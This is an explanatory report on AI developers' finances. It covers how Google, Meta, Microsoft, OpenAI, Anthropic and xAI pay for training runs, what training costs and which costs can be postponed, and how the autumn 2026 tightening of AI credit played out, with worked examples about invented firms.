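# Which frontier AI developers could keep funding training runs through an investment drought

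## How AI developers pay for training, and what a drought would cut off

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Each new model requires a training run, a long computation on many thousands of specialized chips, and the developer has to pay for chips, electricity and staff before the model earns anything. Customers cover part of the cost, and investors and lenders have covered much of the rest because they expect AI to be very profitable later. An investment drought is a period in which investors and lenders stop supplying new money, or offer it only on terms that a developer cannot accept. How long a developer could keep training through a drought depends on the cash its customers bring in, the cash it already holds and the payments it has promised.

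Six American companies do most of the frontier training outside China. Google, owned by Alphabet, makes the Gemini models and earns most of its money from advertising and renting out computing. Microsoft sells software and cloud computing, trains some models of its own and owns a large stake in OpenAI. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and earns almost all its money from advertising. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, still sells its shares privately. Anthropic makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, in this case developing advanced AI responsibly. xAI, founded by Elon Musk, makes the Grok models and now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company.

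### Where a training dollar comes from

The simplest source of the money a developer spends on computing for a training run is its customers. At OpenAI or Anthropic, a customer probably paid for a chatbot subscription or for a model's help with writing software. At Google or Meta, the customer may well have been a business with no interest in AI, such as a shoe company buying advertisements. Catalyst's *Follow the Money* usefully distinguishes money that enters the AI economy from outside, such as Google's advertising income, from money that only passes between AI companies.

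Developers may also pay for training out of cash reserves. Money raised in a share sale last year buys as many chips as the same amount saved from profits, so the source matters only when the reserves need refilling.

A share sale brings in money that the company never has to repay, but it makes each existing share a smaller part of the whole. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, the largest initial public offering ever according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). Such sales depend on investor sentiment. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, point out that AI companies can sell new shares only during short periods, and that shares are an expensive way to pay for long-lived buildings and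 machines.

A company that issues bonds or takes out loans gives up no ownership, but it must pay interest and eventually repay the money. AI companies borrow from banks and bond buyers, and now also from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to businesses. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that these funds have more than $200 billion in outstanding loans to AI-related companies, up from almost nothing.

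With a lease, somebody else raises the money and the developer pays rent. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, describes one such deal for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A company that exists only for this deal borrows from funds and banks, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, who have a claim on the chips if the rent stops. The lenders committed $34.5 billion, which they release in about sixteen stages as the equipment arrives. The chip company Broadcom, which gains from the sale, agreed to absorb part of any loss on $30 billion of that. Large technology firms use similar vehicles for data centers. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) calls this "shadow borrowing", because the firm takes on obligations much like debt while most of the debt is on another company's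 books.

Last, a developer may raise money from its own suppliers. In a compute-for-equity deal, a supplier of chips or cloud services takes a stake in a developer that buys from it, so the supplier's money returns to it as sales. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* calls these arrangements "circular financing" and says the parties disclose their terms poorly. In a drought, this funding would be only as dependable as the supplier's own finances.

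### Profit, loss and cash

*Anatomy of a statement of cash flows*, a guide by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, sorts a company's cash flows into three categories. Operating activities are the ordinary business of selling things and paying the costs. Investing activities include buying property and equipment. Financing activities include selling shares, borrowing and repaying loans. A drought would reduce the cash a company can raise through financing, and what the company can do about it depends on its operating and investing cash flows.

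An invented developer, Harrow, makes the terms concrete. In one year its customers pay it $10 billion, and it pays out $6 billion for wages, electricity and rented computing. The remaining $4 billion is its **operating cash flow**: the cash a business generates from its ordinary activities in a period, before buying long-lived equipment. Harrow then spends $9 billion on chips and a data center. That is **capital expenditure**, or capex: cash spent on long-lived assets. **Free cash flow** is what remains after both:

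free cash flow = operating cash flow − capex = $4 billion − $9 billion = −$5 billion

Harrow's **cash burn**, the amount by which its cash spending exceeds its cash income in a period, is therefore $5 billion a year. It has $8 billion in the bank and a binding promise from its lenders of $2 billion more. Its **runway** is how long that cash and committed credit would last at the current burn:

runway = ($8 billion + $2 billion) ÷ $5 billion a year = 2 years

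Harrow looks much healthier on its income statement. Accountants spread the $9 billion cost over the equipment's working life, as a yearly charge called depreciation. If the equipment lasts six years, the charge is $1.5 billion a year, and Harrow reports a profit of $2.5 billion before interest and tax. The next year it buys another $9 billion of equipment, depreciation doubles to $3 billion, and it still reports a profit of $1 billion. By then it has run out of cash and credit and cannot pay for the next delivery of chips, despite reporting a profit in both years.

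*Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports the same pattern in Alphabet's accounts for the third quarter of 2026, though Alphabet is in no such danger.

A company can also report a large loss while its cash grows. Suppose Harrow once borrowed $5 billion through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Harrow's value then soars, raising the value of the notes to $25 billion. If Harrow carries the notes in its accounts at their current value, it must record the $20 billion increase as a loss, although no money has left the company. Had it bought no equipment that year, it would have reported a $16 billion loss while its bank balance grew by $4 billion. Something close to this happened at Anthropic in the first half of 2026. In *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, Nolan (2026) attributes $72.4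 billion of the company's $80.7 billion net loss to a charge of this kind. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) calculates that the company had positive free cash flow of about $3.45 billion over the same six months.

Cash is thus a better guide than profit to who could survive a drought, but free cash flow can also mislead. A company that buys its chips pays for them upfront as capex, while one that rents them usually pays over time out of operating cash flow. Suppose Harrow had rented its first $9 billion of equipment for six years at $2 billion a year. Its operating cash flow would fall to $2 billion, its capex would drop to zero, and its free cash flow would rise from minus $5 billion to plus $2 billion. It would look far healthier, but it would owe $12 billion in future rent. If the contract were a **non-cancellable commitment**, Harrow would have to pay for the computing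 capacity whether or not it used it. Tully counts $630 billion in Anthropic's infrastructure contracts, 70% of it non-cancellable. A fair comparison of developers has to include these commitments as well as free cash flow.

### Three kinds of drought

An investment drought can vary in severity. In an **equity drought**, the mildest case, a developer cannot sell new shares on acceptable terms but can still borrow. In a **full capital freeze**, it can sell neither shares nor new debt, but its customers keep paying. In a **freeze with falling revenue**, the most severe case, it cannot raise new capital and its customers also cut their spending.

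| Source of money | Equity drought | Full capital freeze | Freeze with falling revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' payments | Continue | Continue | Shrink |
| Cash reserves | Available | Available | Available |
| Credit that lenders have already committed | Available | Available | Available if the borrower still meets the lenders' conditions |
| New shares, whether for investors or suppliers | Shut | Shut | Shut |
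| New bonds and loans | Open | Shut | Shut |
| New leases that rest on fresh borrowing | Open | Shut | Shut |

In an equity drought, the version of Harrow that buys its chips can borrow the $5 billion a year it lacks for as long as lenders trust it to repay, though the interest adds to its burn. In a full capital freeze, it has two years of runway unless it changes its plans. If it stops buying equipment, its free cash flow rises to positive $4 billion and it can keep training indefinitely on the chips it owns, but its stock of chips stops growing. A developer's runway therefore depends on its spending plan, and largely on which spending it can postpone.

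Renting becomes dangerous when revenue falls. Suppose Harrow's customers cut their payments by 30%, to $7 billion. If Harrow buys its equipment and keeps buying at the old rate, it burns $8 billion a year and its runway shrinks to fifteen months. If it stops buying, it still has $1 billion a year to spare. If Harrow rents instead, its costs are $8 billion, including rent it cannot cancel, so it burns $1 billion a year and has no equipment purchases to cut.

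The BIS's annual report notes that when share prices fall, the extra interest that companies pay over the safest borrowers tends to rise. Large falls in the stock and corporate debt markets at once are rare, but the report gives two precedents, the financial crisis of 2008 and the rush for cash in March 2020. A financing freeze and a fall in AI developers' revenue could also be linked. The report warns that disappointing returns on AI could set off a sudden pullback in financing, in which case weak sales would come before the freeze. A freeze could also reduce revenue, since some of the developers' customers are startups that pay with investors' money.

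A drought also doesn't have to reach every developer. Ma (2026), in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*, raises the possibility that Wall Street will keep financing well-qualified borrowers and shut out shakier ones. One developer could then face a full capital freeze while another still sells bonds.

### The usual division into two groups

A common view is that Google, Microsoft and Meta pay for AI out of the profits of older businesses, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI depend on investors. J.P. Morgan Asset Management tells its clients that cash flows are the main source of money for the AI build-out, unlike in earlier infrastructure booms. The investment platform interactive investor describes OpenAI and Anthropic as needing constant financial support because of their massive losses. If this view is right, an investment drought would stop training at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI,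 while the other three would continue.

In *Financing Innovation and Growth* (2009), Brown, Fazzari and Petersen studied American high-technology firms around the research boom of the 1990s. They found that young firms' spending on research and development rose and fell with cash flow and with the money they raised from selling shares, but they found no significant effect of either among mature firms. The effect among young firms was large enough for changes in the supply of finance to explain most of the boom.

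The two-group picture was accurate in 2024. Aldasoro and colleagues confirm that the large technology firms had long carried much less debt than other companies and paid for their investments from operating cash flow. The picture began to grow less accurate in 2025, when, by the BIS's count, the five largest builders of data centers (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) issued more than $100 billion of bonds. Invezz's *AI capex boom shifts focus from models to infrastructure and balance sheets* (February 2026) still held that the big firms could absorb the spending while OpenAI faced tougher economics.

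Using accounts up to the first quarter of 2026, Epoch AI found that the five firms' combined operating cash flow was growing by about 23% a year and their capex by about 70%. If both trends continued, their combined free cash flow would reach zero around the third quarter of 2026. The projected dates were later for the three that train frontier models: early 2027 for Alphabet, the third quarter of 2027 for Meta and the third quarter of 2028 for Microsoft. These were simple extrapolations, and Alphabet's free cash flow reached zero at least two quarters earlier than projected. Alphabet has also raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

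The other group has also changed. Williams (2026) points out in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic now takes in more cash from customers than its operations use, and that at the end of June 2026, Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with larger cash reserves. xAI no longer raises money alone, because it shares a balance sheet with a rocket and satellite business.

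The distinction between self-supporting and dependent developers is still useful, but each developer has to be classified from its own accounts. Alphabet's operations generated roughly $42 billion in the quarter when its free cash flow was negative. Its shortfall came from how fast it chose to build, and it could close the gap by building more slowly, as far as its contracts allow. Most of Anthropic's reserves, by contrast, came from investors, and its commitments total several times what it holds.

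## What frontier training costs and which costs can be postponed

Developers rarely disclose what they spend on training, so most published figures are outside estimates. Some figures cover only the final training run, which produces the model that customers use, while others cover all development compute, including earlier experiments and failed attempts. All development compute together costs roughly four to ten times as much as the final run. In a drought, a developer would have to fund all of this compute or decide which parts to postpone.

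### The cost of a single run

The most expensive training run with a public estimate produced xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it cost about $500 million in 2023 dollars, compared with $40 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers have probably done larger runs since Grok 4 that no one outside the companies can measure.

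To reach such a figure, researchers work out which chips the developer used, how many and for how long. They spread the price of the equipment over its working life, charge the run for the months it occupied the equipment, and add electricity. A second method prices the run as if the developer had rented every chip by the hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

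cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. At 30% utilization, on chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 470 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost roughly $940 million. Denain and Wu allow utilization of 15% to 35% for the main part of training and prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Across those ranges, the same run could cost from $0.6 billion to $2.8 billion.

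The gap between $500 million and $940 million is typical. Cottier and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* and found that rental prices gave costs about twice as high on average. They expected the rental method to overstate the cost, since most frontier developers own their chips or negotiate private rates. The uncertainty is even greater when the number of operations is unknown. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the low values gives $130 million, and multiplying the high ones gives $1.2 billion.

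Growth rates are somewhat more certain than the costs themselves, because an error that affects every model equally cancels out. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year. This is consistent with its other figures. The computation used in frontier runs grows fivefold a year, and a dollar spent on chips buys 49% more performance each year, so spending has to grow about 3.4-fold. An older estimate was 2.4-fold. If the cost of the largest runs has grown at the newer rate since Grok 4, a run finishing in December 2026 would cost close to $3 billion. At the older rate, it would cost about $1.7 billion. In 2024 Epoch AI expected the largest runs to pass $1 billion by 2027, which now looks cautious.

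### Development compute and serving compute

Even $3 billion is a modest sum for companies that raise tens of billions at a time, but development as a whole costs far more than the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on development compute in 2024. They found 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that had to disclose their computing costs to go public. The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The estimates have wide error bars, and one video model accounts for much of MiniMax's higher share.

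A developer short of money could therefore keep its final run and cut exploratory experiments, which account for most of the spending. That would be risky because the experiments show which methods work at scale before the expensive run begins. A company behind the frontier can learn some of these methods from its rivals and may need fewer experiments. MiniMax's figure fits that idea and Z.ai's does not, so the evidence is thin.

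A developer's final training run can also shrink while its spending on development grows. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's spending on development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

The rest of a developer's computing bill is serving compute, which answers customers' requests. The best-known estimate of the split is for OpenAI in 2024, and like other such estimates it relies on guesswork. Press reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving and $1 billion for research, but the research figure was only one year's share of a cost that the accounts spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled it, which brought training and research together to $5 billion, nearly three-quarters of the total. The underlying documents dated from September 2024, so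 the figures included a forecast for the last quarter.

By 2025 OpenAI's spending was split more evenly between serving models and research and development. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that serving cost about $8.8 billion, based on revenue of $13.1 billion and a reported margin of 33%, and that all research and development, including staff, cost $15 billion. Audited figures later put research and development at about $19 billion, according to *Financial Times* reporting relayed by The Energy Mag in *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). The outside estimate was about a fifth too low, unless the definitions differed.

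Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for serving, so development took 60%. Both figures rely on press reports of the company's own projections from late in the year. The prospectus gives firmer totals for 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that sum for the first half of the year, and Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) puts the cost of serving customers over the same months at $2.4 billion. The remainder, about $6.5 billion or 73%, is mostly for development, though it may include some serving, such as free use. Kahn also gives a figure of $9.7 billion for research computing, which is larger than the filing's total for all computing, so it probably includes other costs.

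Google and Meta publish nothing comparable. Epoch AI's first guess is that each company uses about half of its computing power for its AI laboratory and much of the rest for cloud customers and recommendation systems.

These shares can be used to estimate roughly what a leading developer spends on development. Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. At an annual rate of $40 billion, a development share of 60% to 73% is $24 billion to $29 billion a year. If final runs take a tenth of that, they cost $2 billion to $3 billion a year, which is the same order of magnitude as the projection based on Grok 4.

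### Three layers of cost

Developers pay to run chips that are already installed, rent capacity under existing contracts, and build data centers for training runs one to three years away. How much of this spending a developer could postpone depends on what it has already bought or promised to buy.

**Running installed chips** is cheap compared with buying them. Epoch AI models a typical American data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment, a scale that only the largest sites reach. It costs $38 billion to build and equip, then $0.9 billion a year to run. Electricity accounts for about $590 million of the running cost, which Epoch AI bases on 71% average use, 14% extra power for cooling and other overheads, and a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Spreading the cost of construction and chips over their working lives brings the full yearly cost to about $8.5 billion. That would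 be $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted only three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven. An owner that paid for the site without borrowing needs about a tenth of the full yearly cost in cash to keep it running.

Research staff account for 29–49% of the cost of developing a model and energy for only 2–6%, according to Epoch AI's summary of the work by Cottier and colleagues. Much of this pay takes the form of shares. OpenAI's cash payroll is about $1.5 billion a year, based on Sevilla and colleagues' figures for late 2025 (3,500 employees, average base salaries of $310,000 and benefits worth another 40%), and it also awarded $6 billion in stock that year. Stock awards don't use cash, but in an equity drought employees might find their shares hard to sell and ask for cash instead.

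**Renting contracted capacity** is the main cost for OpenAI and Anthropic, which, according to Epoch AI, own very little of the hardware they use. This rent can be hard to postpone. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, even if it leaves the capacity idle. The payments run over seven to ten years and fall due only as the suppliers deliver, so if a supplier ran short of money and finished a site late, Anthropic would pay later too.

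Other contracts are easier to cancel. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes agreements with SpaceX's AI business that would cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore stop paying from the spring of 2027, but SpaceX could also withdraw the chips.

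**Building for later runs** needs the most new capital. Epoch AI puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. A gigawatt site takes about 2.1 years to build. Developers that rent leave most of this spending to other companies. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares Anthropic's small purchases of property and equipment in the first half of 2026 with the leases it had signed that had not yet started.

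| Layer | What the money buys | When a drought reaches it | When training suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running installed chips | Power, maintenance, staff | Last, when cash and revenue no longer cover the bills | At once |
| Renting contracted capacity | Use of chips that other companies own | When the developer's runway ends | Once the supplier cuts off access |
| Building for later runs | Sites, buildings, new chips | First, because new projects need new loans | One to two years later, or more |

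A full capital freeze would stop new construction projects almost immediately but would not affect current training. If it began in January 2027, projects that already had their loans would continue, and the shortage of capacity from projects that never started would appear around early 2029. It could appear sooner, because buildings and chips are often financed separately. For Anthropic's planned sites with the data center company Fluidstack, Epoch AI counts about $15.2 billion of construction debt across five locations, raised before building began. The separate loans for Google's chips cover deliveries over a little more than a year. If a developer's landlord had secured a loan for the building but not for the chips, the developer could have a data center with no chips in 2028.

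Postponing construction saves a great deal of money but weakens the developer's position later. If one developer's stock of chips stopped growing for two years while a rival kept increasing its runs fivefold a year, the rival would end up using 25 times as much computation per run. Better methods make a given level of capability cheaper to train each year, but the rival would benefit from those too. In a drought that affected every developer, the gap would be much smaller.

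### Why cancelling a run may save little

Cancelling the next training run saves a developer little if it has already paid for the capacity or must pay for it anyway. Take a four-month run that fills the one-gigawatt data center in Epoch AI's model. The run's share of the full yearly cost is a third, or $2.8 billion. If the developer owns the site, cancelling saves at most the electricity, about $0.2 billion. If it rents under a contract with a fixed minimum, and its use is within that minimum, cancelling saves almost nothing.

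Cancelling planned spending saves a developer significant money only if it has not yet committed to that spending. Sacra reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of higher-cost short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. A developer can let such contracts expire and decline to sign new ones.

A developer might also cancel a training run so it can earn money from the chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record investment was not buying enough computing power to meet demand. While customers are waiting for capacity, every chip used for training means lost sales. If capital froze completely while demand was strong, a developer might move chips from training to serving customers because it needed the revenue.

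If customers leave, a developer has more reason to move chips from serving to development. Kahn points out that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who can reduce their use or end their contracts with little or no notice, while the company's own commitments run for years. A fall in demand would leave it paying for idle serving chips, which it could use for development at almost no extra cost. Anthropic already has software that distributes its work across several kinds of chip and several cloud providers (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Chips spread over many sites may not suit one very large training run, but they suit experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the results. Denain and Wu note that reinforcement learning uses chips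 in a similar way to serving.

A developer in serious trouble might therefore train more than before for a while. It would stop training when it could no longer pay its suppliers. As Zinner observes, a non-cancellable contract gives the supplier a right to the money, but doesn't guarantee that the developer will have it.

### The funding condition

Whether a developer can pay for its training plan through a drought comes down to one inequality:

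L + T(R − K) ≥ T·D

L is the developer's cash plus committed credit at the start of the drought, and T is the drought's length in years. R is yearly cash revenue. K is the yearly spending the developer cannot cut, which consists of essential staff, interest and non-cancellable compute commitments for serving or development. D is the yearly cost of the planned development compute not already in K, because counting contracted compute in both would make the developer look poorer than it is. The left side is the money remaining after unavoidable bills, and the right side is the cost of the optional part of the training plan.

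If K + D is no larger than R, customers pay for everything and the drought can last indefinitely. Otherwise the plan is affordable for

T = L ÷ (K + D − R)

years. This is the runway calculation again, with the training plan as a separate term. It can also be turned round to give the largest optional plan that the developer could afford through a drought of known length:

D = L ÷ T + R − K

Tarn is an invented lab that rents all its computing. It has $25 billion in cash and $5 billion in committed credit, so L is $30 billion. Customers pay it $20 billion a year. Its unavoidable spending is $24 billion a year: $10 billion for serving compute, $8 billion for development compute and $6 billion for staff and other costs. It also plans to spend $8 billion a year on extra development compute that it has not yet contracted for.

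In a full capital freeze, Tarn falls short by 24 + 8 − 20 = $12 billion a year and can continue for two and a half years. To last three years, it has to cut D from $8 billion to 30 ÷ 3 + 20 − 24 = $6 billion a year. This would reduce its total development compute from $16 billion to $14 billion a year, a cut of one-eighth. In an equity drought, it could instead keep D at $8 billion by borrowing the $6 billion it would lack over the three years, and would only have to pay the interest.

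Now suppose customers cut both their use and their payments by 40%. Revenue falls to $12 billion, and $4 billion of serving compute becomes available for development.

| Tarn's situation | Revenue (R) | Optional development (D) | Yearly shortfall | Years funded | Development compute in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full capital freeze, original plan | $20bn | $8bn | $12bn | 2.5 | $16bn a year |
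| Full capital freeze, reduced plan | $20bn | $6bn | $10bn | 3 | $14bn a year |
| Freeze with falling revenue, original plan | $12bn | $8bn | $20bn | 1.5 | $20bn a year |
| Freeze with falling revenue, no optional development | $12bn | $0 | $12bn | 2.5 | $12bn a year |

If its revenue falls, Tarn cannot last three years, even if it cancels all its optional development. Its unavoidable bills would exceed its revenue by $36 billion over that period, and it has $30 billion. To survive, it would need a buyer or suppliers willing to forgive $2 billion a year. Until the money ran out, it would still be using $12 billion a year of development compute, three-quarters of what it originally planned.

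The formula treats revenue and unavoidable spending as constant, but at a growing developer both change quickly. Suppose that in the full capital freeze Tarn's revenue stays at $20 billion while new contracted capacity arrives, raising K to $30 billion in the second year and $36 billion in the third. Even with D at zero, Tarn's $30 billion shrinks to $26 billion after one year, $16 billion after two and nothing after three. Real commitments can rise this steeply. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations fall due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, well above its annualized compute spending of roughly $40 billion in the preceding quarter. The calculation for a real developer therefore has to run year by year, to check that the money lasts through each year as well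 as over the whole drought.

Committed credit may also shrink when revenue does. Zinner describes an agreement that lets Anthropic request up to $20 billion from Google, subject partly to revenue targets. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets, but if it misses them, Google can defer the money tied to them. If revenue falls during a freeze, a developer with this kind of credit should count only the part it could still draw.

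## The tightening of AI finance in autumn 2026

Between September and early December 2026, lenders became much more selective about AI. Data center builders paid more to borrow, several companies shelved plans to raise money, and AI data center developers largely stopped issuing new high-yield bonds for about two months. No frontier developer lost access to money, but some of the funding for their future data centers became unavailable, so the autumn was a partial test of a drought.

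### What lenders charge for risk

Rating agencies grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay. Grades from AAA down to BBB− are **investment grade**, and bonds with lower grades are called high-yield or "junk" bonds. Many insurers and pension funds hold few junk bonds, so a borrower with a low grade has fewer potential buyers for its bonds and also pays more to borrow.

A **credit spread** is the difference between the yield on a company's bond and the yield on a government bond of similar length. Traders measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If a company's bond yields 5.5% when the matching Treasury bond yields 4.5%, the spread is 100 basis points.

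A borrower can also attract buyers with a **new-issue discount**, which means selling a bond for less than the amount it will repay. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner developing a data center for Meta, had to do this in September. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* treats the sale as one of the clearest signs of trouble in data center finance. 董's Chinese summary of that reporting, *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, gives the terms. CleanSpark sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar, with a yearly interest payment (coupon) of 7.875%. It received about $34.5 million less than it must repay. Buyers would earn roughly 8.25% a year if it repaid everything after five years. CleanSpark also had to promise to repay in installments, which leaves less to refinance at the end.

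### From discounts to a two-month gap

Credit was still getting cheaper in June. Applied Digital, a data center developer, borrowed $1.59 billion at 7%, down from 10% the previous November, as Stan (2026) reported in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*. It sold the notes without a discount, according to Prior (2026) in *Applied Digital (NASDAQ: APLD) Prices $1.59 Billion Senior Secured Notes Offering*.

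Over the summer, the strongest borrowers began to strain the bond market by selling so much debt. By August, Amazon, Alphabet, Nvidia, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX had sold more than $200 billion of investment-grade dollar bonds in 2026, according to 李 in *AI债务狂潮遭遇“消化不良”，华尔街开始重新审视科技巨头发债热潮*. Highly rated technology companies had sold about $13 billion in the same period of 2025. Spreads on about two-thirds of new investment-grade bonds normally narrow in the days after the sale, but spreads on the big technology bonds mostly widened. Some issuers tried to reassure buyers by promising not to sell more bonds for several months.

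By September, weaker borrowers were routinely selling debt at a discount. All four high-yield data center deals since July had sold at a discount, compared with three of the previous ten, according to Morgan Stanley figures relayed by 董. CleanSpark's discount was among the deepest of the past year, even though its tenant has an investment-grade rating. The banks Société Générale, SMBC and MUFG, which had helped lead some of the largest AI data center loans, also became more cautious about new ones.

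Late that month, Oracle gave lenders another reason for caution by sending a force majeure notice to the developer of a data center in New Mexico, citing delays in the site's power supply. Oracle rents out computing power from data centers that other firms often build. A force majeure clause excuses or delays a party's duties under a contract when events beyond its control interfere. People familiar with the project's $18 billion loan said Oracle would owe its rent even if the power never came, so the notice probably did not threaten the lenders' money directly. But data center lenders generally rely on a tenant's promise to pay, and one banker thought the notice might lead some banks to demand stricter protection.

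Worldwide AI-related borrowing fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to *Financial Times* figures cited by Mills (2026) in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects from economic reality*. The comparison somewhat overstates the fall, because June included a $25 billion bond sale by SpaceX. By mid-October, about $18 billion of loans for an Oracle campus, apparently the New Mexico site, were stressed. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, confirmed that the bank was tightening credit. Firmus, an AI cloud company, shelved a share sale that would have valued it at more than $30 billion.

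The sharpest fall was at CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power. Its shares fell 15% on October 14, and its bonds due in 2032 traded at 77 cents on the dollar, according to KSL's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*, a Reuters report. Insuring $100 of CoreWeave's bonds against default cost more than $10 a year (1,000 basis points), while insuring $100 of Oracle's cost a record $2.88. Under the conventional assumption that bondholders recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, those prices imply a yearly chance of default of about 17% for CoreWeave and 5% for Oracle. The true odds are probably lower, since sellers of the insurance expect to be paid for taking the risk.

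In November the trouble spread to the wider stock market, and on November 5 the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, lost $2.5 trillion in value. Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reported four days later that some banks had become reluctant to finance new AI deals, even ones backed by Google or Anthropic. Two sources said this change had taken only a few days. The midterm elections had also worried investors, who expected more oversight of data centers.

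Bloomberg reported that new high-yield deals stopped after September, according to 황 (2026). That Korean report, *AI 데이터센터 업체들 하이일드 본드 시장 복귀*, describes a two-month gap in bond sales by AI data center developers that ended in early December, which means the gap began around the start of October. The gap was limited to high-yield bonds from these developers, and some of them found money elsewhere.

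### Why weaker borrowers suffered first

Spreads rose unevenly over the three months to early December, according to a Reuters analysis of 110 bonds maturing between 2029 and 2033, reported in The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026). The last column converts each rise into the extra interest on a new $1 billion bond, assuming government bond yields stayed the same.

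| Borrower | Median rise in spread (basis points) | Extra interest per year |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 178 | $17.8 million |
| Data center projects | 118 | $11.8 million |
| Chipmakers | 30 | $3.0 million |
| Major cloud companies, including Oracle | 18 | $1.8 million |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 | $1.5 million |

A data center project has to pay for land, buildings and equipment long before it collects rent. If the site opens late, the project may have no other income to pay its lenders. Oracle has other income, but its debts are far larger than the cash it generates. Alphabet could pay interest from its advertising business even if a data center stood empty.

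Higher interest rates also reduce a weak borrower's profit much more than a strong one's. If a project returns 12% a year, a rise in its borrowing rate from 7% to 11% cuts the margin from five percentage points to one. An extra half a percentage point on a $25 billion bond would cost a large technology company $125 million a year. Alphabet's operations generated that much cash about every seven hours in the third quarter.

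Government bond yields were rising too, which gave investors less reason to take risks. A banker quoted by 董 said money was moving toward better credit ratings and better projects. An investor who had bought junk bonds to earn 7% could now get closer to that return from a safer company.

### The premium on the strongest companies

Even the strongest technology companies had to pay more than other highly rated borrowers. In September the spread on bonds from AI-related issuers averaged about 115 basis points, compared with 78 for all investment-grade companies, according to KSL's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*, another Reuters report. BlackRock's Russell Brownback said that some deals with AA ratings were priced more like BBB deals, near the bottom of investment grade. Investors were still keen to lend to other companies, and when the insurance broker Aon borrowed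 $13.5 billion that month, it drew $65 billion of orders.

The gap widened further in the autumn. By early November, the spread on ten-year bonds from the largest cloud companies had risen about 50 basis points since January, compared with roughly 20 for high-quality industrial companies with no ties to AI, according to Bank of America figures in the Reuters report.

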